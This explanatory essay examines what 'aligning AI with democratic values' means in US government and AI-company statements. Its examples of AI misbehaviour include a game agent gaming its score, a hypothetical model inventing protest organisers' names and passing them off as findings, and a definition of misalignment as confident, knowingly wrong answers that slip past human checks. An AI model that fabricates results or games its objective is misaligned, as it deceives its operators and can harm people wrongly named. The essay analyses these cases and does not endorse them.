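# Aligning AI with "democratic values": what the phrase means in US national-security and AI-industry statements

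## What "alignment" and "democratic values" mean

Since 2024, US officials and AI companies, including the White House and OpenAI, have said that AI should rest on democratic values, usually contrasting it with the AI of authoritarian states such as China. The phrase "aligning AI with democratic values" combines a technical term, alignment, with a political one, democracy, and people use both in several senses. People who agree that AI should be democratic can therefore mean different things, such as that an American company should own it or that it should refuse certain orders from the American government.

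### Alignment, misalignment and misuse

Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour match a chosen target, such as its operator's intentions or a set of values. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) starts from a narrow definition common in technical work, in which a system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want, even if what they want is bad. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) splits the problem into a technical part, how to encode values so that a system reliably acts on them, and a normative part, which values to encode. "Democratic values" is at most an answer to the normative part and provides no method for the technical part.

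Misalignment is an AI system acting on aims that neither its developer nor its operator wanted. Misuse is harm done by people who direct an AI system that works as they intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) separates the two by who the adversary is. A hacker who gets a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure is misusing it. A model is misaligned if it gives confident answers that it knows are wrong but that survive human checking. The paper uses "knows" loosely enough to cover a bias that the model picked up in training. It treats mistakes, where the system does harm without knowing it, as a separate category. For example, an AI running a power grid might overload a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.

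Distinguishing misuse from misalignment matters in practice because their remedies differ. A developer addresses misuse by controlling who can use the model and monitoring their requests. To address misalignment, it improves the oversight that shapes the model in training, then restricts what the model itself can access, much as a company would with an untrusted insider.

Shah and colleagues count something as misuse only if it goes against the developer's intent. That condition fits hackers better than governments, since a developer may have signed a contract that permits the harmful use, so "misuse" is easier to apply to state power without the condition. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows "misaligned" to mean in conflict with the intentions of developers, users, communities or society, depending on context. Under this broad definition, a model that faithfully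 carries out a bad order can be misaligned with society, and the word no longer distinguishes it from a model that follows nobody's orders.

Reducing the danger of misalignment can also increase the danger of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that large-scale deliberate misuse needs a fairly well aligned system, because an operator cannot carry out a plan with a system that does not pursue the operator's aims. Their argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), hypothetical AI that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual work, but they think the same tradeoff may hold for present systems, with less at stake. A model perfectly aligned in the narrow sense would therefore be as useful to a secret police as to a health service.

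### Six things a system could be aligned with

Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets for alignment, and a single request can show how they differ. Suppose a tenant is two months behind on rent, and the landlord tells an AI agent, "Get my tenant out by the end of the month."

| Target | The agent does what... | What happens to the landlord's request | Weakness that Gabriel identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
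| Instructions | the person says | It takes the quickest route to an empty flat, perhaps by having the locks changed | Excessive literalism |
| Expressed intentions | the person means | It understands that the landlord wants a lawful departure, and drafts a formal notice | People can intend foolish or harmful things |
| Revealed preferences | the person's behaviour shows they prefer | It finds that the landlord has let every earlier tenant in arrears stay after a phone call, and arranges a call | Many different preferences fit the same behaviour, and some preferences are malicious |
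| Ideal (or informed) preferences | the person would want if rational and informed | It works out that going to court would cost more than the arrears, and proposes a repayment plan | A rational, informed person can still want to hurt someone |
| Interests | is objectively best for the person | It advises selling the flat, because the worry is ruining the landlord's health | What is good for one person may wrong another |
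| Values | it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | It weighs the tenant's claims as well, and may decline to help put a family on the street in winter | Someone has to choose the values |

The failure of literalism in the King Midas fable also occurs in real AI systems. Gabriel cites an agent that learned to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners. It went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

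The tenant's interests count in their own right only when the target is values. Under every other target, they count only as far as the landlord cares about the tenant or stands to gain. This matters for the phrase "democratic values" because privacy, due process and free assembly mostly protect people other than the one giving the order. A model that acts on such values needs some constraint beyond its operator's wishes. Gabriel favours letting people direct the system within moral limits, similar to John Stuart Mill's principle that people may do as they like unless they harm others. That leaves open who sets the limits. Gabriel sees the task as finding a fair way to choose principles among people who will continue to disagree, rather than discovering the true moral theory and installing it.

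### Two meanings of democracy

"Democracy" can mean a procedure in which people choose those who govern them, hold them to account and can remove them. It can also mean liberal democracy, which adds individual rights, the rule of law and limits on what a majority may do. Most countries that call themselves democracies aim at both, so the difference is easy to miss until an elected government acts illiberally.

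Writers list different "democratic values" depending on what they mean by the phrase. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, by the philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024), draws six values from democratic theory. Three are good in themselves: the equal standing of citizens, the authorisation of those who hold power (which includes holding them accountable), and participation in political life. The other three are benefits that democracy brings: conciliation between rival interests, the chance that people change their views by dealing with one another, and better decisions through collective intelligence. All six concern how a community makes decisions, and the list does not include privacy.

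The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a non-binding standard from an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, takes nearly the opposite approach. In its current text, the clause on the rule of law, human rights and democratic values lists these as non-discrimination, freedom, dignity, autonomy, privacy, diversity, fairness, social justice and labour rights, among others, but does not mention elections. An official who cites democratic values with Lazar and Manuali's list in mind and an engineer who tries to build them in from the OECD's list could mean different things without noticing.

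The two meanings can also conflict. A vote on a model's values can produce illiberal ones, and a company can build a model with liberal values without consulting the public. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the blogger Masley imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim and that votes on everything built there. If the Muslims want to buy land for a mosque, they will probably lose the vote, and a democratic procedure will have taken away a minority's freedom of worship. Masley also predicts that if the public voted on the values of today's models, the models would become much more conservative and express less certainty about evolution. The evidence for that prediction is thin, and consists largely of American opinion polling about the Confederate president Jefferson Davis, but the mosque example does not depend on it.

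### Four readings of "democratic AI"

The phrase "democratic AI" has at least four readings, because democracy can mean two things and alignment can have several targets. In each reading, "democratic" describes something different.

- On the **holder reading**, it means AI developed and controlled by democracies and their companies. The test is who has it.
- On the **use reading**, it means AI used only in ways compatible with rights, law and accountability. The test is what people do with it.
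- On the **behaviour reading**, it means a model that itself acts on democratic values, for example by refusing some requests. The test is what the model does.
- On the **procedure reading**, it means AI whose rules were set by a process in which the public had a say. The test is where the rules came from.

A hypothetical case shows how much the two differ. An official of an elected government buys phone location records from a data broker, gives them to a US-built model and asks for a list of the people who organised last month's protests. The model picks out the phones that were early to every march and were at the planning meetings beforehand, matches them to home addresses and returns an accurate list.

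This case satisfies the holder reading because an American company built the model and an elected government is using it. Both facts would be true whatever the official asked for.

The use reading contains three tests: legality, rights and accountability. The purchase may well be legal. In its 2021 final report, the US National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), a bipartisan body of technologists, executives, academics and security professionals, wrote that Congress and the courts still had to assess whether the legal limits on government use of brokers' data were adequate. The same chapter, *Upholding Democratic Values*, names freedom of speech and assembly among the principles at risk from police use of AI, and cites research finding that surveillance discourages people from exercising them. Compiling a list of protest organisers when no crime is suspected fails the rights test, even if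 it is legal. Accountability depends on facts the case leaves out, such as whether any court or legislature will learn that the list exists.

On the behaviour reading, the model fails because it complied, and it would have passed if it had refused. But refusing would also have been undemocratic in one respect, because a private company's product would have overridden an official who answers to voters. People who think of democracy mainly as procedure may find that worse than the list, and may want command reliability, which means that a system dependably carries out orders from the authorised chain of command.

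The procedure reading concerns how the model's rules were made, so the model's response to the request is little evidence of whether the reading is satisfied. The official's government won an election, but that does not show who approved the model's rules. A model could list the organisers and still satisfy the reading if a representative public process had approved a rule permitting such lists. If the company wrote its rules alone, the reading would not be satisfied even if the model refused.

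Up to this point the model has done what its operator intended, so it is not misaligned. Any harm from the list would count as misuse.

In a variation on this example, the records are too patchy to identify more than a few organisers, but the official asked for a full list. The model invents the remaining names, adds plausible addresses and presents them all as findings. Neither the official nor the developer wanted false names. If the model in some sense registers that the names are invented, this is close to Shah and colleagues' own example of misalignment, a confident answer that the system knows to be wrong. If it does not, Shah and colleagues would call it a mistake. The worse possibility is that the model is pursuing a list that looks finished at the expense of a true one.

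Nothing changes on the holder reading, because the same company built the model and the same government runs it. Nothing changes on the procedure reading either, because even if a public process adopted a rule against fabrication, that wouldn't show that the model follows it.

Under the use reading, the presence of innocent people on a police list is a harm, but only as a bad result, like one caused by a corrupted database or a careless clerk. NSCAI's chapter treats wrong results along these lines. It says agencies have to accept some false positives and false negatives from any AI system, so people affected need due process and a means of redress. These protections are sensible for errors and would help someone who found out they were wrongly listed, but the agency would not learn from them that its model fabricates when a task is hard.

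The behaviour reading comes closest to ruling out the invented names, though whether it does depends on what its author counts as a democratic value. Inventing names plainly violates honesty towards the operator, if that is on the list of values, but may not violate a list that consists mainly of things the model should refuse to do. Suppose the official had a court warrant to identify the people who set fire to a building, a request that nobody would want refused. The use would be lawful and the model would be right to help, but even a model with an excellent record of refusing abusive requests could fill gaps in the list of suspects with invented names.

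### Where the phrase came from

The OECD's original text of May 2019 had "democratic values" in the body of a principle headed "Human-centred values and fairness", and the 2024 revision added the phrase to the heading. In both versions, "AI actors" are the ones who should respect these values, meaning the organisations and individuals that build, deploy or operate AI, so the wording supports the use reading. The Japan Times (2019) quoted the guidelines more loosely, as saying that systems "should be designed in a way that respects" democratic values, which is closer to the behaviour reading.

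The phrase also did not at first distinguish one bloc of countries from another. In June 2019 ministers of the G20 (2019), whose members include China and Russia, attached the OECD's sentence to their joint statement as a non-binding principle, although, as The Japan Times noted, neither country had signed up to the OECD text itself. The contrast with authoritarian AI is explicit in the US commission's final report of 2021. Its chair, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and its vice chair, Robert Work, wrote that "The AI competition is also a values competition" and described China's use of AI for surveillance and repression as the opposite of how AI should be used (Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*).

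Both documents deal with a system's own unwanted behaviour mainly outside the part on democratic values. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one working towards "human-defined objectives", which left little room for aims that nobody gave it. The OECD has since changed this to "explicit or implicit objectives" and added a clause on overriding or shutting down systems that "exhibit undesired behaviour". It put that clause under robustness and safety, and intentional misuse under the principle on democratic values. NSCAI separates the subjects less cleanly. It covers robust and reliable AI, and the testing it requires, in a separate chapter, but it also discusses unwanted behaviour in the chapter on upholding democratic values. There, among its concerns for privacy and civil rights, it lists models that change with new data and produce unexpected outcomes, and concludes that AI needs more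 continuous testing than earlier technology did.

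## The view that democracies should lead in AI

The best-known statements about democratic AI since 2024 rest on the holder reading, in which the test is who has the technology. Proponents of this view believe advanced AI will give great power to whoever has it first, so they want that to be countries whose governments answer to voters and courts. Several of the most prominent proponents run companies that would profit from much of what they ask for, which is a reason to check their argument carefully but doesn't show that it is wrong.

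### The case for a democratic lead

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the argument in a July 2024 article in *The Washington Post*, *Who will control the future of AI?* He described two possible futures and wrote that there was "no third option." In the first, the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI and open up access to it. In the second, authoritarian states and movements use AI to entrench and extend their power.

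Altman expected that if authoritarian regimes took the lead in AI, they would tightly control its scientific, medical and educational benefits, force American and other companies to hand over user data, and build new tools for spying on their own citizens and new cyberweapons to use abroad. He thought the United States was ahead but could lose its lead, which he credited to a political system that had left companies, entrepreneurs and academics free to build. In an interview for Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he said the "small 'd' democratic" world had to win, meaning democracy as a system of government rather than the Democratic Party.

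Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives a fuller version of this view in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He first concedes that he sees "no strong reason to believe AI will preferentially or structurally advance democracy". AI can help either side in a conflict, and better propaganda and surveillance suit autocrats in particular. The concession supports his argument, because if the technology favoured democracy by itself, it would matter less who built it first. Since it doesn't, Amodei thinks democracies need to be strong enough to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

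Amodei proposes an "entente strategy" for a coalition of democracies. The coalition would first gain a clear advantage in AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply chain, building quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment that makes them. It would then use AI to achieve military superiority, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off ending the competition and taking the same deal. At best, the result would be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. Amodei also hopes that AI would then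 favour democracy inside authoritarian countries, for example by giving dissidents advice and information that their governments cannot block.

On 24 October 2024 President Biden made a similar argument official in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25. He wrote that losing the technological edge would harm American security and "erode safety, human rights, and democratic norms worldwide". But he also required the United States to use AI within limits, which fits the use reading. The memorandum's objectives include the condition that "any use of AI must respect democratic values" on transparency, human rights, civil rights, civil liberties, privacy and safety.

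OpenAI responded the same day with *OpenAI's approach to AI and national security*, which said that "democracies should continue to take the lead in AI development", guided by values including freedom, fairness and human rights (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI also listed the values that guide its own national-security work. Under "Democratic Values", it wants people to develop and use AI in ways that promote freedom, protect individual rights and foster innovation, and it adds that this means taking steps to "democratize access". Here "democratize" means making AI available to many people, which is a further sense of "democratic". Under "Safety", OpenAI wants people to use AI to reduce risks, improve security and safeguard human rights. Both items concern what developers build and what customers do with it, and neither describes how a model should act.

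In February 2025 Google published almost the same sentence in *Responsible AI*: "democracies should lead in AI development", with equality in place of fairness among the guiding values. Fortune (2025) reported that the same revision of Google's principles dropped its 2018 promises not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Google still commits to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to checking that benefits substantially outweigh risks. Even so, it adopted a statement about which countries should lead while giving up specific limits on what it would do with AI. An American company can satisfy the holder reading more easily than the use reading, because it is already based in a democracy.

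OpenAI (2025) offered a definition in May 2025, when it launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help governments build data centres and to supply their citizens with localised versions of ChatGPT. By its definition, AI is democratic if people build and use it in a way that "protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles". OpenAI gave three examples:

- people are free to choose how they work with AI and direct it
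- governments cannot use AI "to amass control"
- a free market ensures free competition.

This definition mixes different readings of the phrase. The example about governments sets a test for how AI is used, and the test is demanding because it applies to elected governments too. The example about markets concerns the industry rather than any AI system. None of the three examples mentions elections or where a model's rules should come from, though OpenAI says elsewhere in the announcement that it would like to work on "global democratic input to shape AI".

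The definition alone does not require democracies to hold the technology, but OpenAI's plan for advancing democratic AI does. OpenAI calls close partnership with the US government the best way to advance democratic AI, and it expects partner countries to invest in Stargate, its data-centre project, and thereby in continued American leadership. The programme's first foreign data-centre project was in Abu Dhabi, which is not a democracy.

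### Testing the argument

These statements differ in emphasis, but most of them share an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI gives great power to whoever controls it.
2. Someone will have it first, and will gain an important advantage from being first.
3. Governments that answer to voters, courts and a free press abuse power less than governments that do not.
4. Therefore democracies should have it first.

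The evidence for premise 1 is strong, at least in cyber security. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A model called GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security patches that had not yet reached users. But GLM-5.3 comes from a Chinese company, Z.ai, and anyone can download it. A powerful capability may give its first holder little advantage if rivals soon have it too. The argument requires power relative to others, which depends on premise 2.

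Premise 2 assumes that rivals will neither stop nor agree on limits. Altman's claim that there is "no third option" is hard to reconcile with his own request for dialogue with China and for a new international body, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. If rivals can agree to something like nuclear inspections, then agreed limits are a third option, even if an unlikely one. Amodei allows for a deal, but only once the coalition is so far ahead that accepting is its adversaries' best option.

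The physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy "fundamentally flawed". Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote Google's statement about democracies, and within days of it he told Axios (2025) that AI becomes harder to keep safe the more it becomes a race. Supporters of the view can reasonably reply that the race is already under way and that one country's restraint would not end it, but that reply depends on what rivals would do if offered a deal. Altman's evidence on this consists of two statements of ambition: Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever wins in AI will rule the world, and China's aim of leading the field by 2030.

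Premise 3 claims that elections, courts and newspapers expose and correct abuses more often than one-party rule does, which is plausible. The premise allows for abuses in democracies, and Amodei says that injustices happen in them "all the time". It is weaker when the people harmed live abroad, because they cannot vote out the government responsible. The magazine Current Affairs makes a similar criticism of Amodei, calling his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic" and pointing to how the United States uses its military.

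The premise is also about governments, but a company would probably be the first to hold a very powerful system, and citizens cannot vote out OpenAI's board. Altman seems to see part of this problem. Business Today (2026) reports that in February 2026 he argued that concentrating advanced AI in one company or one nation could create long-term risks. That argument does not obviously fit with a plan for lasting American leadership.

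Accountability can also weaken over time. Nguyen and Horowitz discuss the current US government in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argues there that human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances, and he doubts that the current White House accepts limits on executive power. Amodei has also become less confident. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he called it "deeply unclear" whether existing political systems are mature enough for the power that AI will bring. The more power premise 1 attributes to AI, the more the argument depends on premise 3, because courts and elections restrain governments partly through governments' need for many people's cooperation, and a government with sufficiently capable AI might need much less cooperation.

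If someone has to be first, then, an accountable government is likely to be safer than an unaccountable one, for as long as it stays accountable. That is a serious reason to prefer a democratic lead, but it depends on the leader being able to control the system it has built. Nor does being a democracy make everything the leader then does with AI democratic.

### What the holders ask for

Most of the requests in these documents are for industrial and security policy. The last column of the table shows whether any of them describes how a model must behave.

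| Document | Security | Data centres, chips and people | Trade and alliances | Norms and safeguards | Requirement on model behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, July 2024 | Protect model weights and training data from theft | More data centres and power plants; more trained engineers | Clear export controls and investment rules; open models for partner countries | A new international body; dialogue with China | No |
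| Amodei, October 2024 | Military superiority for the coalition | A secure supply chain and fast growth | Deny chips to adversaries; share benefits with supporters | Promotion of democracy | No |
| White House, NSM-25, October 2024 | Counter-intelligence; closer screening of foreign investment | Faster permits and visas; computing power for researchers | Work with allies on AI governance | Safeguards on government use; voluntary model testing | No |
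| OpenAI, October 2024 | Help for cyber defenders | More chips, power and data centres | Work with the US and allied governments | Internal review of each national-security use | No |
| Google, February 2025 | AI that supports national security | None specified | Cooperation among companies and governments that share the values | Weighing of benefits against risks | No |
| OpenAI, May 2025 | Physical security for data centres and models | Data centres in partner countries; investment in Stargate | Partnerships coordinated with the US government | Possible public input in future | Only by implication |

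The United States could meet all four of Altman's requests and still have models that compile lists of protest organisers for any official who asks. Altman comes closest to addressing how models should behave when he writes that leadership in AI is about "exporting the values that the technology upholds", but he does not say which values a model should uphold or how a developer would get it to do so. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* finds a general undertone in the article that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. The requests fit that description, since Altman asks governments to build, protect and trade, and leaves the conduct of models to the companies.

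OpenAI's 2025 definition goes a little further. Its example about users implies that a model should do as they ask, since people cannot direct a model that ignores their directions. Its example about governments may imply that the model should refuse when the user is an official trying to amass control. A refusal, a contract, a law or a decision not to sell could each help prevent that, and OpenAI does not choose among them.

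### From democratic values to American values

After returning to office in January 2025, Donald Trump rescinded the executive order that had called for NSM-25, but not NSM-25 itself. That July, in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), he described the national aim as "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan refers to American values where Biden had referred to democratic ones.

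One part of the plan is about protecting "Free Speech and American Values". In the text that AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, it contains these recommendations:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology should remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.
- The government should buy language models only if their developers keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".
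- A centre within the institute should study Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points" and for censorship.

The plan also calls for "leading open models founded on American values", on the grounds that such models could become global standards for business and research. The contrast with authoritarian states remained after the wording changed. AEI, an American think tank, quotes a passage on promoting rules abroad that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

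The Action Plan's buying rule sets requirements for what a model produces, which Altman, Amodei and Biden did not do. It covers free speech and objectivity rather than the longer list of rights in NSM-25. The plan's recommendation about Chinese models also uses "alignment" in an openly political sense, to mean agreement with a party line.

NSM-25, including its sentence on respecting democratic values, no longer has legal force. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), justifies the change by saying that the old memorandum had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left them dependent on single suppliers.

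NSPM-11 directs agencies to speed up their use of AI "in line with American values". It uses the word "democratic" once, where Trump traces the chain of command back to "our democratic process". It never uses the term "human rights", which Biden used repeatedly in NSM-25. The legal protections Trump names are American: the Constitution, civil liberties, and laws on the privacy of American citizens. Agencies must also ensure that their systems are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Trump defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives". This definition is close to the technical part of alignment and leaves open which objectives to choose.

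Experts disagree about how much this changed. Horowitz sees more continuity than change, since both presidents made people responsible for how the military uses AI. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), says the new text pays "lip service" to rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the text and an executive order on AI security from the same week as signs of a more cautious government. Horowitz has a good case on responsibility within the chain of command. On the wording alone, the clearest loss is for people outside the United States, whose claims rested on human rights rather than American citizenship.

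The companies have kept the older language. Google (2026) reports that its 2025 principles still guide its work, and Altman still spoke of democratic values in February 2026.

### How long a lead lasts

Whether a democratic lead is worth pursuing depends partly on how long it can last. The best public evidence comes from comparing the strongest closed models, which are American, with the strongest open-weight models, which are Chinese. Companies run closed models on their own servers, while anyone can download the trained parameters of open-weight models and run them.

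*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. This count rises by one each day until a stronger open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, compared with 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, two earlier Chinese models, at their releases. The gap at release seems to be shrinking, though three releases are too few to establish a trend.

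The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. China therefore leads by about three months among models that other countries can freely adopt, which are the ones the Action Plan wanted to be "founded on American values".

By most other measures, the closed models have a longer lead. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general capability for the first part of 2026. In cyber security, one of Altman's main worries, Barry compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models and put the gap at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK's AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). *What comes next with open models*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, gives a historical range of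 six to eighteen months. By contrast, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported a general ranking in which Kimi scored 55 at its launch in October, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at 58.

None of these figures measures the gap between the two countries directly. As Raschka points out, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the American lead could be longer. The comparisons also leave out Chinese models whose weights are not public, and including them could shorten the estimated lead.

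On this evidence, American companies have kept a lead of roughly two to seven months. A Chinese model that anyone can download will probably match today's closed American models within a year. A lead of a few months helps defenders, who can repair software before attackers have the same tools. But it is too short for Amodei's strategy, because building a coalition, sharing benefits and waiting for adversaries to give in would take years. The coalition would have to keep renewing its lead throughout those years or turn it into a more durable advantage.

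Computing power is the best candidate for a durable advantage. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. A government that downloads a model still needs chips to run millions of copies, so the difference in usable power may be much larger than the difference in test scores. This supports the chip restrictions in Amodei's strategy. Still, a roughly sevenfold advantage in new computing capacity has so far produced a lead of only months in released models. Some of what the leaders learn also reaches their rivals. In NSPM-11, Trump directs agencies to help companies guard against "malicious distillation attacks", in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of a better one.

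## The view that democratic values limit what governments may do with AI

Democracies that lead in AI have to decide how to use that lead, however long it lasts. Some supporters of the use reading think democratic values bind those countries as much as their rivals and rule out certain uses of AI, even ones that would help a democracy win.

This view shares a premise with the case for a democratic lead, that accountable governments abuse power less. A government that uses AI to watch its critics or steer its citizens' beliefs becomes less accountable, which weakens the reason for wanting it to lead. Amodei, who wants democracies to gain military superiority through AI, accepts this limit. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he argued in his January 2026 essay that democracies should use AI for defence in all ways "except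 those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries." He listed four tools that autocrats could use for oppression: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI strategic advisers. He drew an absolute line against democracies using mass surveillance or mass propaganda on their own people.

### Anthropic's two exclusions

Amodei applied the argument to real contracts in February 2026, during a dispute with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The department wanted a contract term allowing "any lawful use", which would let the military use a model for anything the law allows, without limits added by the supplier. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he refused to drop two exclusions and gave a different kind of reason for each.

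Amodei called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". He conceded that some of it is legal, but said this is only because the law has not caught up with AI. For example, the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can automatically combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, and do so for a whole population. The list of protest organisers compiled from purchased phone records would be a small case of this. He is therefore claiming that an elected government can act lawfully and still violate democratic values.

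He excludes fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, because he considers today's best AI systems too unreliable to power them. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that proper guardrails "don't exist today". Anthropic had offered to help the department make such systems more reliable, and the department had not accepted.

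As AI improves, the case for the surveillance exclusion gets stronger, because a better model can build more complete profiles, but the case for the weapons exclusion gets weaker. If a future model selected targets as reliably as trained soldiers do, and someone built the missing guardrails, Amodei's stated reasons would no longer count against selling it. Benjamin Wittes, the editor of the national-security law publication Lawfare, reads the statement the same way. In *Thinking About Anthropic's Red Lines*, Wittes (2026) writes that the weapons limit depends on current technology and "is not a point of principle".

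One democratic objection to autonomous weapons is that they would let a government act without the cooperation of soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Making the weapons more reliable would make this worse. Amodei comes close to this objection when he praises the critical judgment of professional troops, but he treats machines' lack of it as a problem that oversight and guardrails could solve.

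Wittes supports Anthropic's right to set limits but doubts that they are clear. He suspects that the weapons exclusion currently covers no real cases, because the US military does not use such weapons. The surveillance exclusion does affect current work, but "mass surveillance" has no settled meaning in American law. Cameras outside the Pentagon that match every visitor's face against those of known terrorists are a legal form of mass surveillance. Anthropic must mean to exclude some lawful surveillance, since otherwise it would not object to any lawful use, but it has not said which.

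A Pentagon official also complained of grey areas. Peter Asaro, who campaigns for robot arms control, told Scientific American that the complaint could be sincere, because AI makes surveillance hard to define, or that officials could be using it to avoid saying they want the excluded uses.

Wittes suggests limiting the exclusion to the covert, warrantless gathering of bulk data on Americans, and letting the model analyse data that the government already holds. That would be clearer, but it would allow much of what Amodei wants to prevent. In the example of the protest organisers, the model only analyses records that the official has already bought, so the narrower exclusion would permit it.

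### OpenAI's principles

OpenAI has loosened its rules on military work. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the company prohibited all military use of its models until January 2024. According to OpenAI, its usage policies in October 2024 still banned anyone from using its technology "to harm people, destroy property, or develop weapons".

In July 2026 OpenAI published its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*. They also cover its existing work for the Department of War, as the company explained in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (OpenAI, 2026). There are four principles:

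- **Benefit to people.** OpenAI supports government uses that benefit the public. It accepts that protecting people can involve force and intrusions on privacy, and leaves those decisions to governments that answer to their publics and respect the rule of law.
- **Shared values.** It gives priority to partners who share its values, and expects to work with the United States and its allies.
- **Democratic institutions.** It accepts an obligation to ensure that AI strengthens these institutions and does not concentrate power, for example by helping courts, lawmakers and auditors understand the technology.
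- **Human judgment.** In national security and law enforcement, AI should support people's judgment, and people should remain accountable for the outcome.

OpenAI then says it will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions about individuals without appropriate human judgment, the use of force without such judgment, or the evasion of law, elections or oversight. The last category includes helping with war crimes and other gross violations of human rights.

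OpenAI defines surveillance in more detail than Anthropic does. OpenAI counts surveillance as domestic if a government carries it out on its own population or on anyone else within its jurisdiction, so the definition covers tourists and asylum seekers as well as citizens. For domestic surveillance, OpenAI rules out "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring". It also rules out using inferred sensitive traits to disadvantage identifiable people, retaliating against people for lawfully exercising their rights, and fabricating evidence.

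This definition covers analysis, which Wittes would leave out, but the words "unauthorized or unconstrained" make it weaker than Amodei's exclusion. Suppose an agency analyses everyone's purchased location records under a signed legal authority and an internal rulebook. OpenAI could support this programme because it is authorised and has some constraints, whereas Amodei objects to lawful programmes of this kind. The rule against retaliation might still protect the protest organisers, though the agency could say it only wanted to know who they were.

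#### What "appropriate human judgment" requires

OpenAI requires people to make informed decisions about the conditions under which a weapon operates, including the type of target, the area and the length of time, but it does not require a person to approve each action the weapon takes. For example, a commander might send drones to destroy any tank inside a marked area over the next six hours and let the drones pick the tanks. OpenAI's principles could allow this even though no person approves the individual strikes. OpenAI gives targeting systems "heightened scrutiny" without banning them, and it does not distinguish between offensive and defensive operations.

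The requirement still rules some things out, because judgment must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". OpenAI says it can fail when reviewers defer to the system, lack the time to check it, or cannot understand it or step in. An officer who approves a new target every ten seconds would presumably not meet this standard.

But OpenAI does not say how much judgment is appropriate. The Pentagon uses the same word in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* points out, the directive does not define "appropriate", and the US government has called it a flexible term. In NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum, Trump ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year (White House). If OpenAI reads the word as the Pentagon does, OpenAI's limit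 could change whenever the Pentagon changes its policy.

#### What changed after October 2024

OpenAI's October 2024 ban covered any use of its technology to harm people, regardless of who made the decision. The 2026 principles allow OpenAI to support a lethal strike if accountable people exercised appropriate judgment in deciding to carry it out. OpenAI attributes the change to developments in AI capabilities, safeguards and threats.

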